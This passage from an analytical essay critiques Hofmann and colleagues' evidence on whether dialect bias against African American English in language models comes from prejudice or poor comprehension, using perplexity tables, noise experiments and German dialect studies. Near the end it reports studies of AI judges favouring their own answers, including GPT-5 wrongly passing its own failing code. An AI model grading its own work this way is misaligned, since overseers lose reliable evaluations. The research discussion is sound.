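4. If poor understanding caused the stereotypes, models that understood AAE better would show weaker ones.

Hofmann and colleagues do not state the last premise, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

### The scores by model size

The table combines the perplexity and stereotype scores that Hofmann and colleagues report, and adds the ratio of AAE to SAE perplexity. The figures for RoBERTa and T5 are pseudo-perplexities, so they are not comparable with the perplexities of the GPT models.

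| Model | Parameters | Perplexity on AAE | Perplexity on SAE | Ratio | Stereotype strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 120 million | 460.0 | 140.9 | 3.3 | 0.087 |
| GPT-2 medium | 350 million | 353.3 | 112.8 | 3.1 | 0.090 |
| GPT-2 large | 770 million | 310.7 | 100.0 | 3.1 | 0.105 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 296.3 | 95.7 | 3.1 | 0.089 |
| RoBERTa base | 130 million | 80.4 | 16.9 | 4.8 | 0.118 |
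| RoBERTa large | 360 million | 44.8 | 12.3 | 3.6 | 0.166 |
| T5 small | 60 million | 89.3 | 31.9 | 2.8 | 0.005 |
| T5 base | 220 million | 42.0 | 15.5 | 2.7 | 0.074 |
| T5 large | 770 million | 27.9 | 11.3 | 2.5 | 0.073 |
| T5 3B | 2.8 billion | 20.9 | 10.0 | 2.1 | 0.113 |
| GPT-3.5 | 180 billion | 267.5 | 143.0 | 1.9 | 0.187 |

(The preprint gives RoBERTa's sizes as 1.3 and 3.6 million, which look like misprints. Hofmann and colleagues call T5 small "by far the smallest model" and put RoBERTa large in a size class that starts at 350 million. The sizes in the table fit both statements.)

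### Perplexity and size

Within each family, every larger version has a lower perplexity on AAE. From the smallest version to the largest, it falls by 36% for GPT-2, 44% for RoBERTa and 77% for T5. These are fair comparisons, because the versions of a model share an architecture and training data. The ratio of AAE to SAE perplexity also shrinks, though it never comes close to 1, and for GPT-2 it hardly changes. (In DeepMind's Gopher models, too, the gap between the two sets of tweets did not close with size.)

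The pattern does not hold between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 has over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, but its perplexity on AAE is only 10% lower. On SAE its perplexity is 143.0, slightly higher than that of the smallest GPT-2, which has 120 million parameters. GPT-3.5 clearly understands standard English at least as well as that model, so these scores do not rank models by comprehension.

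GPT-3.5's mean perplexity may be high because the model was trained on human feedback, which can raise perplexity on tweets. A handful of extreme scores may also have raised the mean. The standard deviation of GPT-3.5's perplexity on SAE is 480.1, more than three times the mean. If the scores followed a log-normal distribution, the geometric mean would be about 41 for GPT-3.5 and 94 for the smallest GPT-2, so the larger model would have the lower perplexity, as expected. But GPT-3.5's ratio of AAE to SAE perplexity would then be about 4.0 instead of 1.9, and its dialect gap could be one of the largest in the table instead of the smallest.

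### Better prediction and better understanding

Comparing different sizes of one model avoids many of the problems with perplexity, because the texts, the tokenizer and the training data stay the same. Perplexity is most likely to track comprehension in this kind of comparison, and T5 3B probably does understand AAE better than T5 small.

It is unclear how much better the larger models understand AAE, because Hofmann and colleagues did not test whether any of these models could interpret it. Lower perplexity could come largely from better guesses about spelling and slang. Even after improving with size, GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, may understand little AAE. Its perplexity on AAE is twice the smallest version's perplexity on SAE. T5 is the only family whose larger versions predict AAE better than its smallest version predicts SAE. If all four versions of GPT-2 understand AAE poorly,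 the incomprehension explanation predicts that all four will be biased, as they are.

The incomprehension explanation could concern how well a model understands AAE or how much worse it understands AAE than SAE. The relative gap is arguably the better test, because stereotype strength compares the two dialects, and equal difficulty with both would not explain a harsher judgment of the AAE writer. For GPT-2, the perplexity ratio (3.3 to 3.1) and stereotype strength (0.087 to 0.089) both barely change, as the explanation would predict. The results for RoBERTa and T5 are harder to reconcile with it, because their ratios shrink while their stereotypes get stronger.

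Fleisig and colleagues collected ratings that support a similar argument without relying on perplexity. Speakers rated GPT-4 better than GPT-3.5 for comprehension but also found it more stereotyping. Abdullah and Orji take this as a sign that more capable models are not reliably less biased. The ratings measure comprehension more directly than perplexity does, but they cover only two models, which may differ in much more than size.

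### Stereotypes and size

Hofmann and colleagues describe a "clear trend" towards stronger covert stereotypes in larger models, but the three model families differ. As size increases, stereotype strength stays roughly the same in GPT-2, rises in RoBERTa, which has only two versions, and rises in T5 from almost nothing.

The trend looks clearer in their graph, which groups the models into four size classes. Averaging the scores in the table by class gives 0.070 for small models, 0.082 for medium, 0.109 for large and 0.187 for very large. But each class contains a different mix of families, and a few models have a great influence:

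- Without T5 small, the average for small models is 0.103, so there is almost no difference between small and large.
- RoBERTa large counts as a large model and GPT-2 medium as a medium one, although they are nearly the same size. If RoBERTa large were in the medium class, medium models would average 0.110 and large ones 0.095.
- GPT-3.5 is the only very large model, and it differs from the others in its training as well as its size.

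Training on human feedback probably does not account for most of GPT-3.5's high score. Its predecessor GPT-3, which had no such training, scored 0.153, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. GPT-3 is much larger than GPT-2 XL, which scored 0.089, so stereotypes may well get stronger in models larger than the GPT-2 family. But GPT-3 and GPT-2 are different models, so size may not be the only reason GPT-3 scored higher.

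The decisions that models made about people show a less regular pattern. Besides the mock trials for an unspecified crime, Hofmann and colleagues had models choose between life and death for a convicted murderer, and between a high and a low IQ for the writer of a text. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the harsher answer after AAE than after SAE. (T5's vocabulary lacks the words "acquitted" and "convicted".)

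| Model | Convicted | Sentenced to death | Judged to have a low IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 6.3 | 13.7 | −1.2 |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.5 | 0.2 | 6.6 |
| GPT-2 large | 4.3 | 17.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| RoBERTa base | 4.4 | −4.2 | 12.1 |
| RoBERTa large | 19.1 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| T5 small | – | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| T5 base | – | −5.4 | 4.7 |
| T5 large | – | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| T5 3B | – | 3.0 | 12.6 |
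| GPT-3.5 | 18.0 | 10.8 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4 | 14.5 | 4.3 | 11.5 |

Hofmann and colleagues note that some smaller models go against the general pattern, as GPT-2 base does on IQ, and say this fits with prejudice being weaker in small models. But GPT-2 XL, the largest of its family, shows no bias in convictions, while the smallest version does. In eight comparisons between the smallest and largest versions of a family, the larger model has the wider gap in five. GPT-4 also has smaller gaps than GPT-3.5 on all three decisions.

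The practical conclusion still holds, because neither table suggests that scale reliably removes the bias. The causal argument could also rest on a weaker premise, that stereotypes do not fade as models grow. If GPT-2 XL really understands AAE much better than the smallest GPT-2 does, its unchanged stereotypes also need an explanation.

### What else grows with size

The premise that better understanding would weaken the stereotypes holds only if nothing else changes. A larger model also learns more about the world, including more of the stereotypes in its training text, and may be better at recognising who is likely to have written something. These changes could strengthen its stereotypes even while better understanding weakens them.

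A simple formula shows how the two effects can combine. Suppose that stereotype strength has one part due to prejudice and another due to misunderstanding:

$$\delta = p\,r + k\,(1-u)$$

Here *r* is the share of AAE texts that the model recognises as AAE, and *p* is the strength of the stereotypes it applies when it does. The share of AAE texts that it understands is *u*, and *k* is how much misunderstanding a text adds to the stereotypes. With invented numbers, and both *p* and *k* set to 0.10, a small and a large model might compare like this:

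| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Texts recognised as AAE (*r*) | 20% | 90% |
| Texts understood (*u*) | 40% | 80% |
| Stereotype strength from prejudice | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Stereotype strength from misunderstanding | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Misunderstanding causes three quarters of the small model's bias and about a fifth of the large model's. Total stereotype strength still rises with size, as it does for RoBERTa and T5, so someone who saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that misunderstanding played no part.

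If misunderstanding were the only cause, *p* would be zero and the total would fall as understanding improved. But the scores for RoBERTa and T5 rise with model size. If the larger versions do understand AAE better, this is evidence that poor comprehension is not the whole explanation, though it may still contribute.

### Recognising a dialect

A model must, in effect, recognise that a writer speaks AAE before it can apply a stereotype about AAE speakers to the text. It can do this without understanding the text. For example, it could learn that "finna" tends to appear near certain descriptions of people without learning that the word means "about to". But a model that learns more about AAE will probably get better at both recognising and understanding it. If prejudice is the cause, stereotyping should therefore increase as understanding improves, at least until the model recognises the dialect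 reliably.

T5 small does not seem to have reached that point. The adjectives it associated most with AAE were mixed: faithful, ignorant, sensitive, suspicious and loyal. For the next size up, they were dirty, lazy, ignorant, stupid and rude. The adjective scores of the three larger T5 models correlated with one another at more than 0.85, but T5 small's correlated with theirs at only 0.3 to 0.4. When the prompt named Black people, however, T5 small had a stereotype strength of 0.088, the highest of the eleven models in that test. It seems to have learned some of the stereotypes without learning to connect them with the dialect. This is only one model, and its scores varied between prompts, but the contrast is what one would expect if a model has to recognize the dialect before it can associate stereotypes with it.

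Differences between model families may have a similar cause. The stereotype strength for "finna" was 0.230 in RoBERTa but 0.023 in T5, which was not significantly above zero. T5 was trained on C4, the collection of web pages whose block list removes a disproportionate amount of AAE, so the word may have been too rare there for the model to associate it with anyone.

A small model might also respond weakly to any change in a prompt. T5 small's response to the explicit mention of race suggests that this does not fully explain the result, but a proper check would measure each model's general sensitivity. Abdullah and Orji included such a check in their study of housing judgements. They replaced the dialect texts with trivial differences, such as whether a person likes red or blue, and recorded how much the adjective scores changed. Dialect changed the scores only modestly more than these trivial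 differences did. Repeating the check at each model size would show whether larger models become more sensitive to dialect in particular or to prompt changes in general.

Causal Map's *Hofmann et al* (2024), a blog post about the preprint, proposes that the important signal is the switch of dialect when an AAE tweet is quoted in a prompt written in SAE. Larger models may be better at detecting the switch and at picking up its associations in their training text, such as those from courtroom scenes in crime dramas. The post offers this as speculation and reports no experiment. A good test would be to put AAE and SAE quotations into prompts written in AAE. If the stereotypes largely disappeared, the switch would be a major part of the cause.

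### Larger models and German dialects

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, which Hofmann co-wrote, has the most systematic comparison of model sizes. The researchers took 350 Wikipedia passages in seven regional dialects, such as Bavarian and Alemannic, and paired each with a version in standard German. They told models that the two versions were by different writers. In the association task, the model assigned adjectives to one writer or the other. In the decision task, it wrote a short profile of each writer and then recommended, for example, which one should visit a job stall for psychiatrists and which should visit one for farmworkers.

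The study included a smaller and a larger version of each of four recent models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Aya Expanse). The larger version was two to ten times the size of the smaller one. Comparing the two sizes of each model on six traits, such as "uneducated" and "careless", gave 24 comparisons for each task. The researchers also ran both tasks with only a label, such as "writes in Alemannic German dialect", instead of the passages. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the two sizes differed significantly.

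| Task | What the model saw | Larger model more biased |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Dialect text | 18 of 20 |
| Association | Label only | 14 of 19 |
| Decision | Dialect text | 22 of 22 |
| Decision | Label only | 17 of 18 |

This trend is much more consistent than the one for AAE, and it holds in newer models that follow instructions. The comparisons are not independent, since they all come from the same four pairs of models. One of the six traits, "friendly", is favourable to dialect speakers, so a higher score means closer agreement with human stereotypes but not necessarily more hostility. Some of the trend may come from small models doing the tasks badly, because a model that assigned adjectives partly at random would score closer to zero.

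The researchers hypothesize that larger models are more biased because they usually have a better grasp of content, tasks and the world, and this knowledge may amplify subtle prejudices. They leave open to what extent a model infers a writer's dialect group from the text alone.

In the tests with labels, the models had no dialect text to misunderstand, yet the larger version was still more biased in 31 of the 37 significant comparisons, so something other than comprehension of dialect text must make bias grow with size. The same factor could increase bias when the models are given dialect text, and could hide any reduction that came from understanding it better. The German results therefore strengthen the case for prejudice as a cause, but they also show why a rise in bias with size is weak evidence about the effect of comprehension.

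### Newer models and AAE

Studies confirm that bias against AAE speakers persists in models newer than those Hofmann and colleagues tested, but the studies do not isolate the effect of size. Abdullah and Orji tested ten open-weight models on 260 of the tweet pairs that Hofmann's team had used. Mean perplexity was 242.7 on AAE and 70.7 on SAE, a ratio of 3.4, which is no better than GPT-2's, although the text samples differ. Negative adjectives such as "shady" were more likely after AAE in nine of the ten models when the prompt was about a prospective neighbour, and in all ten when it was about a roommate. The models came from different developers and included both base and instruction-tuned versions, so differences between them could have many causes besides size.

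*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* compares Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, which is far larger than Llama. Each model rated tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models rated one tweet at a time, Llama looked less biased than the others on one measure and more biased on another. The first measure was the average difference between the SAE and AAE ratings, divided by how much that difference varied from pair to pair. Llama had the most traits with weak effects on this measure. The second was the average size of the difference, regardless of which dialect it favoured, and Llama had the largest gaps. Erratic ratings lower the first measure and raise the second, so if small models are more erratic, the choice of measure could determine whether bias appears to rise or fall with size.

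## The argument from noisy text

Large and small models differ in much more than how well they understand AAE, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of comprehension alone. In another comparison, Hofmann and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the models the same and changing the text. They compared AAE tweets with SAE tweets that a program had garbled at random. The models predicted the garbled tweets much worse than the AAE ones, yet the garbled tweets evoked weaker stereotypes about their writers.

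The experiment was mainly designed to test whether models respond negatively to any text that departs from SAE. The claim that poor comprehension does not cause the prejudice appears only in the last sentence of the discussion. A good control for departures from SAE may not be a good control for comprehension, and most of the problems below come from treating it as one.

### How the experiment worked

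The researchers started with the SAE translations of AAE tweets from Groenwold's team. A program altered each word with a probability of 25%. It was equally likely to change characters within the word or whole words, and it inserted, deleted or substituted them at random. New words came from the 5,000 most frequent in a large corpus of American English. One tweet, "My mother disappoints me sometimes...why does my life have to be harder?", became "KMy mother disappoints sometimes...why does my life have to bWe harder?"

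The researchers then ran matched guise probing on all ten versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, with the noisy text in place of AAE. They also measured each model's perplexity (pseudo-perplexity for RoBERTa and T5) on the same texts. In this test, a positive stereotype strength means that garbling a tweet made the stereotypical adjectives more likely relative to the others.

| Model family | Stereotype strength, AAE | Stereotype strength, noise | Noise as a share of AAE | Perplexity, AAE | Perplexity, noise |
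|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.099 | 0.065 | 66% | 339 | 882 |
| RoBERTa | 0.142 | 0.089 | 63% | 59 | 303 |
| T5 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 14% | 46 | 127 |

Averaged over all ten versions, stereotype strength was 0.048 for noise and 0.097 for AAE. Pseudo-perplexity for RoBERTa and T5 together was 186 on noise and 50 on AAE. The differences between noise and AAE are statistically significant in every family. A rough correction for skew still leaves perplexity 2.7 to 4.3 times as high on noise as on AAE, so skewed averages do not explain the perplexity gap.

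### What the result refutes

As an argument about comprehension, the experiment needs four premises:

1. Models have higher perplexity on noisy text than on AAE.
2. The higher a model's perplexity on a text, the less well the model understands it.
3. Noisy text evokes weaker stereotypes than AAE.
4. If poor understanding caused the stereotypes, the text that models understood less well would evoke the stronger ones.

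The measurements support premises 1 and 3, which together refute the hypothesis that bias rises with perplexity regardless of the kind of text. GPT-2's mean perplexity on SAE tweets is about 112. Taken at face value, the means imply that AAE adds about 1.1 nats of surprisal per token and noise adds about 2.1. If only the amount of extra surprisal mattered, noise should evoke stereotypes nearly twice as strong as AAE does, with a strength of about 0.18. The measured strength is 0.065.

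Anyone who attributes the bias to unfamiliarity therefore has to explain why less familiar text has a smaller effect. The experiment is good evidence for the narrower conclusion about departures from SAE in general that Hofmann and colleagues draw in *Nature*. Refuting the incomprehension explanation also requires premises 2 and 4, which the experiment did not test.

### Noisy text can be easy to understand

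The program left most of each tweet intact. If it inserted, deleted and substituted words equally often, it removed or replaced only about one word in 12. One word in eight had a single wrong character, and an extra word occasionally appeared. In the example above, only the word "me" is missing, and a reader can easily supply it.

A few damaged words can still account for most of a text's surprisal. Take the SAE sentence "There is some food in the fridge". A character error might turn "food" into "foWod", which a tokenizer would probably split into several unlikely pieces. An AAE speaker might say "It's some food in the fridge", one of the examples in *Multi-VALUE*, where "it" means "there". With invented surprisals, the three sentences could compare like this:

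| Sentence | Tokens | Total surprisal (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is some food in the fridge | 7 | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| There is some foWod in the fridge | 9 | 31.0 | 31 |
| It's some food in the fridge | 7 | 14.5 | 7.9 |

The garbled word contributes 20 of the noisy sentence's 31 nats. The noisy sentence has about four times the perplexity of the AAE one, but hardly anyone would misunderstand it. A reader who does not know this use of "it" could misread the AAE sentence as an answer to "What's that smell?" without noticing.

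Yang found that newer models lost more accuracy on AAE problems than on noisy ones. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 are older and may be worse at repairing typing errors, so premise 2 could still hold for them. Some random edits also change a sentence's meaning, as when the program deletes "not".

### Why noise evoked any stereotypes

Noise evoked about half as much stereotyping as AAE overall, and nearly two thirds as much in GPT-2 and RoBERTa. That is a lot for random errors unconnected to any group of speakers, and it suggests that part of the reaction to AAE could be a reaction to unusual text in general.

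Hofmann and colleagues reply that the result is unsurprising because noise sometimes produces AAE features by accident. For example, deleting "is" creates an absent copula, and deleting the last letter of "running" creates "runnin". These accidents probably happen too rarely to explain much of the result. The program would delete a given "is" about one time in 24. It would drop the final "g" from "running" about one time in 168, because it would have to pick that letter out of seven.

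Suppose, generously, that every tweet had three words whose deletion would produce an AAE feature, and that each feature evoked as much stereotyping as the absent copula did in the researchers' test of short phrases (0.058). Accidental AAE would then add an average of about 0.007 to the stereotype strength of the noisy tweets, only about a seventh of the 0.048 the researchers found.

A more likely reason is that errors make a writer look careless or poorly educated. "Lazy", "ignorant" and "stupid" are all part of the 1933 stereotype of African Americans, so a model that links bad typing to these words will score above zero even if the text does not suggest anyone's race. Models could have learned that link from people who mock others' spelling online.

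If this general reaction grows as text departs further from SAE, it should be weaker for AAE than for the noisier text. It would then account for less than half of the stereotype strength of AAE on average, and less than two thirds in GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The remainder would need a cause specific to AAE, which could be prejudice or a tendency to misread AAE forms.

T5 provides the best evidence for a specific cause. Its score of 0.010 on noise is small enough to be due to chance, given how much the score varied between prompts and versions. Yet T5 responded clearly to the AAE tweets, which it predicted much better than the noise. It was therefore not simply responding to how unusual the tweets were.

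### Random errors and consistent misreadings

Premise 4 assumes that more misunderstanding means more measured bias. This need not be true, because stereotype strength is an average over many texts. Random errors cause different misunderstandings in different tweets, which might make one writer seem lazier and another more hard-working, so their effects largely cancel. But a dialect form is the same every time it appears, so a model may misread it the same way every time, and those effects would not cancel.

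For example, a model that always interpreted the remote-past "been" in "he been working there" as "used to" would wrongly represent every person described this way as no longer working there.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each misreading moves the log ratio for "lazy" up or down by 0.2. If a model misreads 30% of AAE tweets, always in the direction of "lazy", the average log ratio rises by 0.06. If it misreads 50% of noisy tweets, with 55% of those misreadings towards "lazy" and 45% away from it, the average rises by only 0.01. The model understands the noisy tweets less well but shows a sixth of the bias on them, even though misreading is the only cause of bias in both cases.

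The measure of bias could have a similar effect. A model that treated a text as nonsense might find "stupid" and "ignorant" more likely descriptions of its writer, but there would be no reason for it to do the same for "musical" or "religious", which also count towards stereotype strength. If noise raised the probability of only the words about intelligence, its average stereotype strength would be lower than that of AAE even if it raised those words just as much. Hofmann and colleagues call the effects of noise "qualitatively" different from those of AAE, but their evidence is the weaker average and the higher perplexity. Scores for individual adjectives would show whether noise and AAE have the same effect on the words about intelligence.

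Some of the details are hard to explain by consistent misreading, though it remains a possible explanation. For example, GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 each associated AAE most strongly with the adjective "dirty", and it is hard to think of a grammatical misunderstanding that would make a writer seem dirty. Learned prejudice explains that association much more easily.

### A peak at moderate unfamiliarity

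Bias might also be strongest for moderately unusual text. A slightly odd sentence could suggest that the writer has trouble with English, while a badly garbled one could look like the result of a broken keyboard or a damaged file, which would give a model little reason to judge the writer. Some of the noise in the experiment does not look much like human error, since people rarely type a capital letter in the middle of a short word, as in "bWe".

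GPT-2's scores fit a curve in which stereotype strength rises with perplexity and then falls. Stereotype strength is zero for SAE by definition, 0.099 for AAE at a perplexity of 339, and 0.065 for noisy text at a perplexity of 882. Comparing AAE with one much noisier text cannot show whether stereotype strength peaks at perplexities near that of AAE or whether the model reacts specifically to AAE.

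Hofmann and colleagues also found that sentences with at least three AAE features evoked stronger stereotypes than sentences with one. This could be because more features make the dialect easier to recognise, or because stereotyping peaks at moderate unfamiliarity and these sentences are not unfamiliar enough to reach the peak. Garbling 5% or 10% of the words, as well as 25%, would be more informative. If no amount of noise evoked stereotypes as strong as those for AAE, a peak at moderate unfamiliarity could not be the whole explanation.

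### Other dialects

The researchers ran a separate experiment to find out whether models respond to AAE in particular or to dialects in general. They used passages from CoQA, a collection of short texts with questions about them. Ziems's team had already converted these passages into AAE, Appalachian English and Indian English. The researchers compared the dialect and SAE versions of the first five sentences of each of 226 short stories.

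Stereotype strength was statistically significantly higher for AAE (0.029) than for Appalachian English (0.015), and the score for Indian English (0.006) was not significantly above zero. Hofmann and colleagues had expected some effect for Appalachian English because it shares features such as "ain't" with AAE and its speakers are also stereotyped as unintelligent.

These passages evoked much weaker stereotypes than tweets did. Even for AAE, the strength was less than a third of the 0.097 found for tweets, perhaps because stories lack the spelling and slang of Twitter. A low score for Indian English means only that it did not evoke the stereotype of African Americans. A model could still be biased against its speakers in a different way.

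The preprint gives no perplexities for the three dialects, so this experiment cannot show how bias relates to familiarity. *Multi-VALUE* is more useful here because it tests how well models answer dialect questions about SAE passages from CoQA. The researchers trained the smaller version of RoBERTa on the SAE questions, then measured how closely its answers matched the correct ones on a 100-point scale. The table shows how many points it lost on dialect questions, next to the stereotype scores.

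| Dialect | Stereotype strength, GPT-2 | Stereotype strength, T5 | Stereotype strength, RoBERTa | Points lost by RoBERTa on dialect questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.053 | 5.2 |
| Indian English | 0.007 | −0.015 | 0.046 | 5.7 |
| Appalachian English | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.022 | 2.7 |

Averaged over all three families, the result counts against the incomprehension explanation, because Indian English evokes almost none of the stereotypes even though it is about as difficult as AAE, at least for RoBERTa. For RoBERTa alone, however, AAE and Indian English both evoke stereotypes about twice as strong as Appalachian English does. RoBERTa also loses about twice as many points on those two dialects, as one would expect if poor comprehension contributed to the bias.

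This match does not deserve much weight. It involves only three dialects, and the stereotype scores average the smaller and larger versions of RoBERTa, while the question-answering losses are for the smaller one alone. One study also put the dialect in the stories, while the other put it in the questions.

T5 gives a different result. *Multi-VALUE* tested T5 on turning questions into database queries, and the share that the 220-million-parameter version got exactly right fell by 9.6 percentage points in Indian English, 5.6 in AAE and 4.4 in Appalachian English. None of T5's stereotype scores for the three dialects was significantly above zero, and the lowest was for Indian English, where its accuracy had fallen most. So the experiment shows that the 1933 stereotype is more closely tied to AAE than to the other two dialects, but it does not rule out that comprehension matters in some models.

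### Single forms

Testing one form at a time removes many of the differences between whole texts. The natural comparison for "finna" is "fixin to", which means the same thing and is typical of dialects in the southern United States. Hofmann and colleagues found a stereotype strength of 0.070 for "finna" and 0.033 for "fixin to", a statistically significant difference.

The two forms express the same message, so the models must have responded to something about the form. The researchers believe it was the social associations of "finna", and it could be. But "fixin" looks more like a standard English word, so "fixin to" might be easier for models to predict or interpret. Perplexities for both forms would have helped to rule out a difference in familiarity, and asking the models what the phrases meant would have tested comprehension. RoBERTa also contributes about two thirds of the average score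 for "finna", so the difference may come largely from one model family.

The researchers also invented a form that AAE does not have, "he am going" in place of "he is going". Its stereotype strength was −0.005, so it had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that models do not apply the stereotypes to just any sentence with non-standard grammar. The result is consistent with the low score for "she sing", a real AAE form that also differs from SAE only in subject-verb agreement.

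"He am going" does not help to decide between prejudice and poor comprehension. It is not associated with any group of speakers, and anyone who knows SAE can understand it, so both explanations predict that it will evoke no stereotypes. An invented form that was also hard to interpret would have been a better test.

### The German replication

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* repeated the noise experiment with newer models, including GPT-5 Mini and versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The researchers reran the association task with garbled standard German passages in place of the dialect ones.

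The program altered each word with a probability of 50%, twice the rate in the English experiment. At 25%, the noisy and dialect passages had differed too much in token count. Dialect spellings tend to split into more tokens than standard words, so the researchers needed more errors to get noisy text of similar length. The correction was sensible, since a model might otherwise respond to the number of tokens, but it does not make the two kinds of text equally hard to understand.

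All the models showed more bias against dialect than against noise on every trait except "friendly". The difference was significant for every model on "careless" and "rural", and for most models on the other traits. "Rural" is a weak test, because typing errors are no evidence that someone lives in the countryside. "Careless" is a stronger one. If models were reacting to apparent mistakes, a writer with errors in half of all words should seem extremely careless, but the models associated carelessness more strongly with the dialect writer.

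The higher noise rate has an unclear effect on the comparison. If bias grows with the amount of deviation, doubling the noise made the test stricter, and dialect still evoked more bias. If bias peaks at moderate unfamiliarity, the extra noise may have pushed the garbled text further past the peak. The study reports stereotype results only for the 50% rate, so it cannot show which happened.

Perplexity was significantly lower on the dialect passages than on the noisy ones, and the researchers conclude that the models seem familiar with the dialects. This is a low standard for familiarity. Text with random changes to half its words is very hard to predict, and a model could do better on Bavarian just by recognising the words it shares with standard German. The models tested on the Mainz dialect could define very few of its words, so the models in this study may well have understood the noisy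 standard passages better than the dialect ones, even though they predicted the dialect better.

### Matching noise to dialect

The noise in both experiments departed further from the standard than dialect did, at least as measured by perplexity. A fairer control would use errors that change the text about as much as dialect does. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, used such a control to study the filters that block harmful requests to image generators. For each dialect, they added random typing errors to SAE prompts until the prompts were as far from the originals as the dialect versions were. They measured this distance with CLIP, a model that represents texts and images as lists of numbers.

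One filter flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in SAE, but 32.4% of the same prompts in AAE and 43.8% in Chicano English. Matched typing errors did not have the same effect. Across the filters and dialects, dialect caused a change up to 28.29 percentage points larger than typing errors did. Kim and colleagues conclude that the filters respond to dialect features rather than to unusual text in general.

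The filter that flagged so many AAE prompts was about as likely to flag Indian English as SAE, and it flagged Jamaican English less often. This also suggests that particular forms matter more than a dialect's distance from SAE. However, these filters screen for harmful content and do not describe the writer, so the results are only indirect evidence about stereotypes.

The matching avoids comparing dialect with much noisier text, but it does not control for comprehension. A text with a harmless spelling mistake and a text with a word that the filter misreads can be equally far from the original in CLIP's representation. To test the incomprehension explanation with noise, researchers would have to match the dialect and noisy texts on how often a model correctly answers questions about them, then compare how the model judges their writers.

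## Whether unfamiliarity itself causes bias, and how to test for it

Apart from prejudice and poor comprehension, bias could come from a tendency to mark down text that differs from what a model has learned to predict. A model with this tendency could judge the writer of an AAE tweet harshly even if it understood the tweet perfectly and had learned nothing about AAE speakers as a group.

Take the sentence "she finna help". A model might rate its writer lower for any of three reasons:

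- Misreading: the model takes "finna" to mean "finally", or treats the sentence as garbled, so it judges the writer by a message the writer never sent.
- Unfamiliarity: the model correctly interprets the sentence as saying that she is about to help, but "finna" is rare in its training text and it rates rare wording lower, whoever uses it.
- A group stereotype: the model associates "finna" with Black Americans and applies stereotypes about them to the writer.

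All three can occur together. The table shows what would happen in three experiments if only one of the causes were at work.

| Experiment | Misreading | Unfamiliarity | Group stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the AAE text after showing it | Bias falls | No change | No change |
| Replace the AAE with clear text that is equally hard to predict but suggests no group | Bias disappears | No change | Bias disappears |
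| Show SAE text and state that its writer speaks AAE | Bias disappears | Bias disappears | Bias remains |

The noise experiment by Hofmann and colleagues is the closest to the one in the middle row, and its results don't rule out that unfamiliarity accounts for some of the bias.

### Do model judges prefer predictable text?

Developers often use a language model to grade answers from several models, including its own. These graders tend to favour their own answers, and *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) proposes that this is because those answers are more familiar to them.

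The researchers used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two models. Of the eight judges they tested, GPT-4 favoured its own answers most. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

They then grouped the pairs of answers by how much the judge's perplexity differed within each pair. Most judges tended to choose the answer with the lower perplexity, and four of the six in this analysis did so more strongly than people. For most judges, the preference was about the same whether or not one of the answers was their own. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured low perplexity more than people did.

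This is evidence that familiarity affects judgments, but it has gaps. The analysis leaves out GPT-4, the model with the strongest self-preference, because Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain its perplexities. They also compared existing answers instead of varying only perplexity, so the judges may have been responding to style or length. They suggest that answers with high perplexity may come from domains the judge does not fully comprehend. If so, misreading could partly explain the preference.

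Later work suggests that familiarity is not the whole explanation. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models judge whether code would pass tests whose results the researchers already knew. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code on 38.0% of the tests that the code had failed, compared with 1.9% for code by unrelated models.

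Pombal and colleagues also sorted the outputs into quarters by perplexity for nine open-weight judges. Even in the quarter with the lowest perplexity, judges were 1.48 times as likely to wrongly pass their own code as other models' code. The ratio was only 1.03 on medical answers, and it was not clearly different from 1 on a test of following instructions. The ratio for code was 1.88 when judges identified their own code and 0.72 when they did not. So judges may favour their own code because they recognise it, much as a model might apply a stereotype because it recognises a dialect.

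Researchers still disagree about how common self-preference is. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference across ten judges after controlling for quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) recommends comparing how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. If a judge errs only because the question is hard, it should favour both about equally. Research on dialect needs a similar baseline, such as text that is as hard for the model as AAE but has no link to a stereotyped group.

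### Language bias and perplexity

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, asked whether judges' bias against answers in some languages is really a preference for low perplexity. They used multiple-choice questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages. A judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer, often one in English and one in another language, and was prompted to choose the better one regardless of the answers' language. Most judges still favoured English answers when the question was in English.

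To measure perplexity, the researchers first had the judge answer each question without seeing the options. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the two options in the style of the judge's own answer, and the researchers calculated perplexity only on the words that carried the answer. They did this so that an answer would not get a high perplexity just because the judge would have phrased it differently.

They then fitted two regressions:

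$$y=\alpha_0+\alpha_1\,\Delta$$

$$y=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\Delta+\gamma_{\text{language}}$$

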